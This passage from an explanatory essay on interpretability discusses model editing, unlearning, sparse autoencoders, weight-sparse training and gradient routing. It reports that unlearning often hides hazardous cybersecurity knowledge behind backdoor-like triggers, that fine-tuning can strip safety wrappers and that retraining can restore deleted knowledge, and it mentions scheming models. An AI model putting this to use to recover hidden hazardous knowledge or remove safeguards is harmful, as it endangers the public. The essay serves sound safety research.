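The last row explains most of the gain. The original model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and Astra removed a direction associated with repetition from selected parts of the model. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent check in which the unedited model scored 44–52% in its default setting, with long-form reasoning switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck this way, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

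So the edit uncovered an ability that the model already had, much as deleting a few neurons did for Jain's letter counters. The result is still good evidence that a small, targeted change can remove a behaviour without ruining others. But finding the change took Astra 80 runs of code and 20.3 hours, including a 4.7-hour service outage.

### Forgotten or hidden?

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge that could help someone do harm. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material on cybersecurity. The usual test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing should score about 25%. Some of the models scored close to that.

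A model can score low because it has lost the knowledge or because it fails to use it. According to 凤凰网, the researchers therefore also measured the probability each model assigned to the written-out answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The other nine models may also retain the knowledge, because this measure could miss it too.

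The methods seem to hide knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the computation, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test work this way. In other models, the answer seems to form partway through the network, and later layers suppress it.

Both arrangements resemble patches, since the new machinery exists to counteract the older machinery. A model that had never learned the material could give equally unhelpful answers without either the old or the new machinery. The unlearned models have both because their developers started from a finished network, and this makes the two arrangements some of the clearest kludges in language models.

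The training objective probably encourages a model to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. It rewards the model for answering badly on the forbidden subject, and suppressing answers takes fewer changes than removing knowledge spread over many neurons. Once the answers are bad enough, the objective puts little pressure on the weights that store the knowledge. Weight decay could in principle shrink those weights, but only if nothing else depended on them, and neurons such as the one for "John" are also used to recall harmless facts.

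A barrier to harmful answers can be useful even if the model still has the knowledge to give them, but it may not last. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they fine-tune a model for an apparently unrelated purpose.

### A tangled network or a crude method?

An edit may fail because its target is entangled with other things the network computes, or because the method changed the wrong weights. The networks that compute |x| and |y| show how these two causes interact. Suppose we want to double the output for |x| without changing the output for |y|. A crude edit doubles the weights going into every neuron that |x| uses, while a careful edit doubles only the weights from those neurons to the output for |x|. The table gives the results for x = 3 and y = −1.

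| Network | Edit | Output for \|x\| (should be 6) | Output for \|y\| (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | Crude | 6 | 1 |
| Shared neurons | Crude | 6 | 0 |
| Shared neurons | Careful | 6 | 1 |

The crude edit works well enough on the tidy network but breaks the entangled one. The careful edit works even on the entangled network, so a failed edit is weak evidence of entanglement until researchers have tried better methods on the same network.

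With real networks, researchers can hold either the structure or the training method fixed and vary the other. Lehman and Stanley varied the structure. They retrained both kinds of skull network in the same way, and only the evolved one kept the rest of the face intact. Kutasov and colleagues varied the method and found that the way the training responses were written made a large difference. They also taught models the contents of Claude's constitution, using either documents or chats that contained the same information. The models trained on documents recalled the facts better and made up fewer.

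When edits to single facts go wrong, it is harder to tell how much is due to the network and how much to the editing method. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which needn't match the connections people see between facts. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines whether an edit spreads better to a related fact when the two facts' gradients are similar, meaning that training on either would change the weights in similar ways. Both papers attribute much of the problem to the network. But ROME searches for a value that produces "Chicago" in answer to one question, and the search doesn't require the model to mention Illinois. Such a method would probably fail on implied facts even if the network were fairly tidy.

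Damage to unrelated facts is better evidence of entanglement than difficulty in deleting a fact, provided the damage persists when researchers use methods designed to avoid it. A fact could be hard to delete even from a tidy network. Such a network could build its knowledge of García Márquez from reusable concepts such as "novelist" and "Latin America", with no separate part for the authorship of one book. Unlearning has mostly failed before entanglement becomes an obstacle, because a network can meet the training objective without removing any knowledge. Some developers try to avoid the problem by training a network from the start to confine certain knowledge to chosen parts.

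## How should interpretability proceed if networks are partly kludged?

A kludge limits how short a faithful explanation can be. If a mechanism is a long list of special cases, a complete account has to include every one of them, and a better tool can't make it shorter. When the cases follow a rule, the account can be much shorter. The table of answers for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits to write out, but the rule fits on one line. A table of random answers would almost certainly have no such rule, because fewer than one in a thousand such tables has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the full list.

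A network that memorises random answers isn't a kludge, because nothing simpler would do its job. A kludge has a short description that is right about what the network computes but wrong about how. For example, "it outputs the size of x" predicts every output of the patched network for |x|, but not that ablating the second neuron changes the output for an input of 4 from 4 to 6. The short description is enough to predict ordinary behaviour, but anyone who wants to edit the network needs a longer one that explains how it works.

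### A poor tool or a messy network?

A long, tangled explanation can also be an artifact of the interpretability tool. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers set a tiny network's weights by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" if exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results.

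The researchers then applied a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of tool Lindsey and colleagues used to replace Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons with features. Only a few of its features are active at once, and each feature can write to every later layer. On the tiny network, the transcoder used eight features, all in the first layer. Four each detected one of the input combinations that make the answer true, and the other four detected pairs that fail the check.

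This lookup table gives the right output for all 16 possible inputs, but it leaves out the second layer, which the real network needs. The error comes from the training penalty, which penalizes active features but adds almost nothing when a feature that is already active writes to another layer. A reader of a post on the same experiment suggested trying inputs between true and false, where the lookup table and the real mechanism should give different outputs.

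To tell a poor tool from a messy network, researchers can first test the tool on networks whose mechanisms they know, some tidy and some deliberately messy, and then where there is nothing to find, such as in an untrained network. If the tool passes both tests and still returns a long list for the network being studied, the mess is probably real. To show that the mess is also needless, they have to produce a simpler network that does the same job with the same resources. The evolved skull network is an example of such a simpler counterpart to the trained one.

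### Taking a trained network apart

Sparse autoencoders, the best-known tools for decomposing a network's activity into features, do badly on tests of this kind. Their training penalises both active features and errors in rebuilding the activity from them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The paper also tested, on real models, autoencoders with either the features' directions or their patterns of activity fixed at random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at changing a model's behaviour. So a list of readable features with good scores is weak evidence that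 the network itself uses those features.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights instead. Their method writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the activity along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, as a ROME edit does. A helper network predicts which pieces matter for each token. Training keeps the number of pieces predicted to matter small, but also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is weakened or removed. A search procedure called the adversary looks for the most damaging combination.

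Testing the removal of pieces in "any combination" is important for finding kludges. Suppose we split the patched network for |x| into the clean network, an unwanted surplus of 0.5 relu(x), and a patch of −0.5 relu(x). Removing the surplus and the patch together changes nothing, so if we tested only that, we would count both as unimportant and conclude that the network was clean. Removing either one alone changes the output, so the stricter test keeps both in the explanation. The stricter test also rules out a decomposition with one invented piece for every training example, which would reproduce all the outputs but reveal nothing about the network.

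Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many of the pieces responded to recognisable kinds of text. The decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had after 8–27% of its training, depending on how the researchers treated the unimportant pieces. That compares well with an earlier test on GPT-4. In that test, an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activity of just one layer, and GPT-4's performance fell to the equivalent of 10% of its training.

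The explanations are still incomplete. The adversary did moderate damage when it searched for 20 steps, but in 320 steps it found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal wrecked the output.

One example shows how much a lenient test can miss. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">". The researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces that would make this prediction with everything else switched off, and found one with 14. That set failed completely against the adversary. On a slightly shorter prompt, a search that included the adversary kept 162 pieces.

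The number 162 may not be the true length of the explanation either. An adversary can combine bits of random interference that would never matter in practice, so a test that is too strict would reject good explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how strict the test should be, and they say the field lacks a general measure of how simple a piece is. Without one, researchers can compare the lengths of two explanations but can't say how complicated a mechanism is. The traces also show which pieces influence which others, but not the function that connects them.

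Reading neurons directly, as Arora and colleagues do, avoids training a second network, but the resulting circuits need the same strict tests.

### Training with very few connections

If trained networks are hard to take apart, developers could train tidier ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This method penalises extra connections much more directly than weight decay does and is closer to the connection cost that made Clune's evolved networks modular.

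The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one with everything else fixed at its average activity. At the same overall loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary one. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

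Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. An explanation that predicts an unexpected mistake is much more convincing than one that only fits the examples it came from.

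Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the small circuits in models trained on children's stories, though less clearly on one of three tasks. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when Rita went to the woods", the circuit had to output "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 parts.

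The search also found wrong explanations for things the model really could do. In sentences about two people, the model usually chose the pronoun that matched the first person. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one man and one woman, and it often returned a circuit that chose the pronoun of the gender opposite to the second person's. That rule works on those sentences but fails when both people have the same gender, a case the full model usually got right.

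Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori also used a harsher kind of ablation than Gao and colleagues, and this gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. The sixteenfold difference needs checking with a stricter search. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support, reporting that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

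Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Sparse models also have many more neurons for the same number of nonzero weights, so their small circuits don't prove that ordinary networks' circuits are larger than necessary. To study ordinary networks, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The method worked less well in a second example.

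### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing confines chosen knowledge to a chosen part of a network, without trying to make the whole network readable. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this by letting each training example update only certain parts of the network. Developers can later remove an ability by deleting the part that learned it.

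Related knowledge tends to collect in the same place. When researchers confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its running sum, that number also came to represent words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". This helps with confining dangerous knowledge, because developers can't label every relevant document.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by 6%. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to normal took 92 million tokens of further training, as many as for a model trained without articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 13 million. We would expect this difference if ordinary unlearning adds a patch over knowledge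 that is still there.

In the largest test so far, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*) added small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on virology always updated the virology module but updated the rest of the network only half the time. Deleting a module gave a model much like one trained without that subject, so one training run could replace five. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They also tested whether retraining could easily restore the deleted knowledge, but used only about half a million tokens, so a better-equipped attacker might recover more.

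These modules meet the definition of a module by design, but they may be as kludged inside as any other part of a network. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to delete one. However, developers have to decide before training what they may later want to remove.

### Rewarding patterns that compress well

Sheppard and colleagues try to make the mechanism itself more regular. Their "unified factored organizer" is an autoencoder that trains alongside the main network. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it compresses its input through a very narrow layer, often just two numbers wide, and then tries to rebuild it. In one version, the input is a single neuron's activity across many training examples. The autoencoder can rebuild a symmetrical or repeating pattern more accurately than an irregular one.

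The main network's loss then has two parts:

total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error

The factor λ starts at zero and rises early in training, so the main network can begin learning the task first. The researchers rescale each neuron's activity before compressing it, because otherwise the main network could reduce the error by shrinking all its activity. They also train the autoencoder only on the parts of its input that it already rebuilds best. If it learned from everything, it would adapt to the irregular patterns instead of pushing the main network to change them.

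The method was tested on division modulo 97, using a two-layer transformer and eight runs per setting. A run counted as a success if the model grokked, which here meant getting at least 99% of unseen problems right.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Median steps with weight decay | Successful runs | Median steps without weight decay | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 8 of 8 | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
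| One neuron across examples | 48,000 | 7 of 8 | – | 1 of 8 |
| One attention connection across examples | 8,000 | 8 of 8 | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| A layer's neurons on one example | 31,000 | 8 of 8 | 66,000 | 8 of 8 |
| A layer's attention on one example | 13,000 | 8 of 8 | 16,000 | 8 of 8 |

Some of the gain comes from compression alone. With an autoencoder that kept its random starting weights, the two settings that compress a whole layer still took only 41,000 and 33,000 steps with weight decay. The step counts also exclude training the second network.

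Faster grokking shows that the main network reaches a general solution sooner, but not that the solution has fewer needless parts. In the butterfly experiment, the version that compresses single neurons produced many redundant ones, as expected, since a hundred copies of one smooth pattern are as easy to compress as one. The method should therefore discourage irregular clutter more than redundancy. Its results also vary with the random starting weights, and the researchers haven't tested it on large models. It currently needs sequences of fixed length in which each position always has the same role.

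### How much understanding is enough?

None of these methods gives a full account of a large language model.

| Method | Largest test described above | What researchers get | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | One layer of GPT-4 | A list of features | The features may not be the network's own |
| Splitting the weights | 67 million weights | Pieces they can test by ablation | Explanations fail against a long adversarial search |
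| Weight-sparse training | Small models of Python code | Small circuits | 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
| Gradient routing | 5 billion weights | Parts they can delete | They must choose the subjects before training |
| Unified factored organizers | A two-layer transformer | More regular activity | A second network to train |

Some researchers conclude that partial understanding will have to be enough, while others think the field should keep aiming for full understanding. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding would be most useful where different explanations predict the same behaviour,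 for example when a model may be scheming. Future AI systems will also probably differ from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on those systems.

The first commenter on the essay argues that the goal is unattainable because AI models absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could hold a complete explanation in mind. Answering a single question with certainty isn't much easier, the commenter argues, since it requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. The commenter was once more hopeful about good approximate arguments, but thinks self-repair and negative heads make even those hard in practice. Gao and colleagues concede part of this in their paper, writing that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

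Cloud and colleagues say that full understanding isn't necessary, because controlling a few properties that matter for safety, such as whether a model has hazardous knowledge, may be enough for strong guarantees. Goodfire, where several of Bushnaq's co-authors work, also expects progress without a complete account. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that broad traits such as caution are fairly easy to detect and shape. Goodfire wants to inspect what a model would learn from each training example and keep only some of it. For instance, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang could learn the mathematics but not the slang. Just blocking the direction that represents pirate talk fails, because the model finds another way to learn it. Goodfire says that other methods work, but the essay doesn't give the results.

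Whether partial understanding is enough depends on the claim. Researchers can test a claim about one part of a network, such as "Deleting this module removes most of the model's virology knowledge", by deleting the module and trying to retrain the model. A claim about the whole network, such as "This model will never deceive its users", also covers special cases that no test has triggered. Kludges make these broader claims much harder to support, because a mechanism that is clean on ordinary text may have an exception attached to it.

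Kludges also make it harder to build a full understanding out of partial explanations. Another reader of Gao's essay asks whether every small region of the data might have its own good explanation, with no single one for the whole. This would be true of a network that handles each region with separate machinery. Bushnaq and colleagues' strict test addresses the related problem of combining explanations of different examples. If the pieces that explain one example don't interfere with another example, researchers can combine the two explanations and expect the result to work for both. Their decomposition may not yet be robust enough to allow this.

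### Should researchers judge what they find?

Sheppard and colleagues think the field describes representations without asking whether they are any good. Researchers who assume that a capable network must have learned well will blame their tools whenever they can't read it, so they will never conclude that it has learned a jumble, and nobody will try to fix it. Sheppard and colleagues want a theory of what good representations are, and suspect that training networks to be easier to read could sometimes make them more capable. They compare networks to two students who get the same exam mark. If only one can explain her answers, her classmates will probably decide that she understands the subject better.

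A representation can be alien to people and still be excellent. Sheppard and colleagues accept this, and write that nobody yet knows enough about what makes a representation good to tell such a representation from a bad one. Researchers should therefore be cautious about calling a representation bad because they can't read it. The counter that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines looked fragmented until Gurnee and colleagues described it as a curve. But much of the last layer of InceptionV1 became readable only after Cammarata retrained the network with a newer design, which suggests that the problem in that case was in the network.

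Researchers therefore need to judge a representation with tests that don't depend on whether people find it readable. Besides looking for a simpler network, they can check how many examples the original network needs to learn something related and how much it forgets while learning it. These tests can give different results, and how much a network forgets can depend on what it has to learn, as it did for the evolved skull network.
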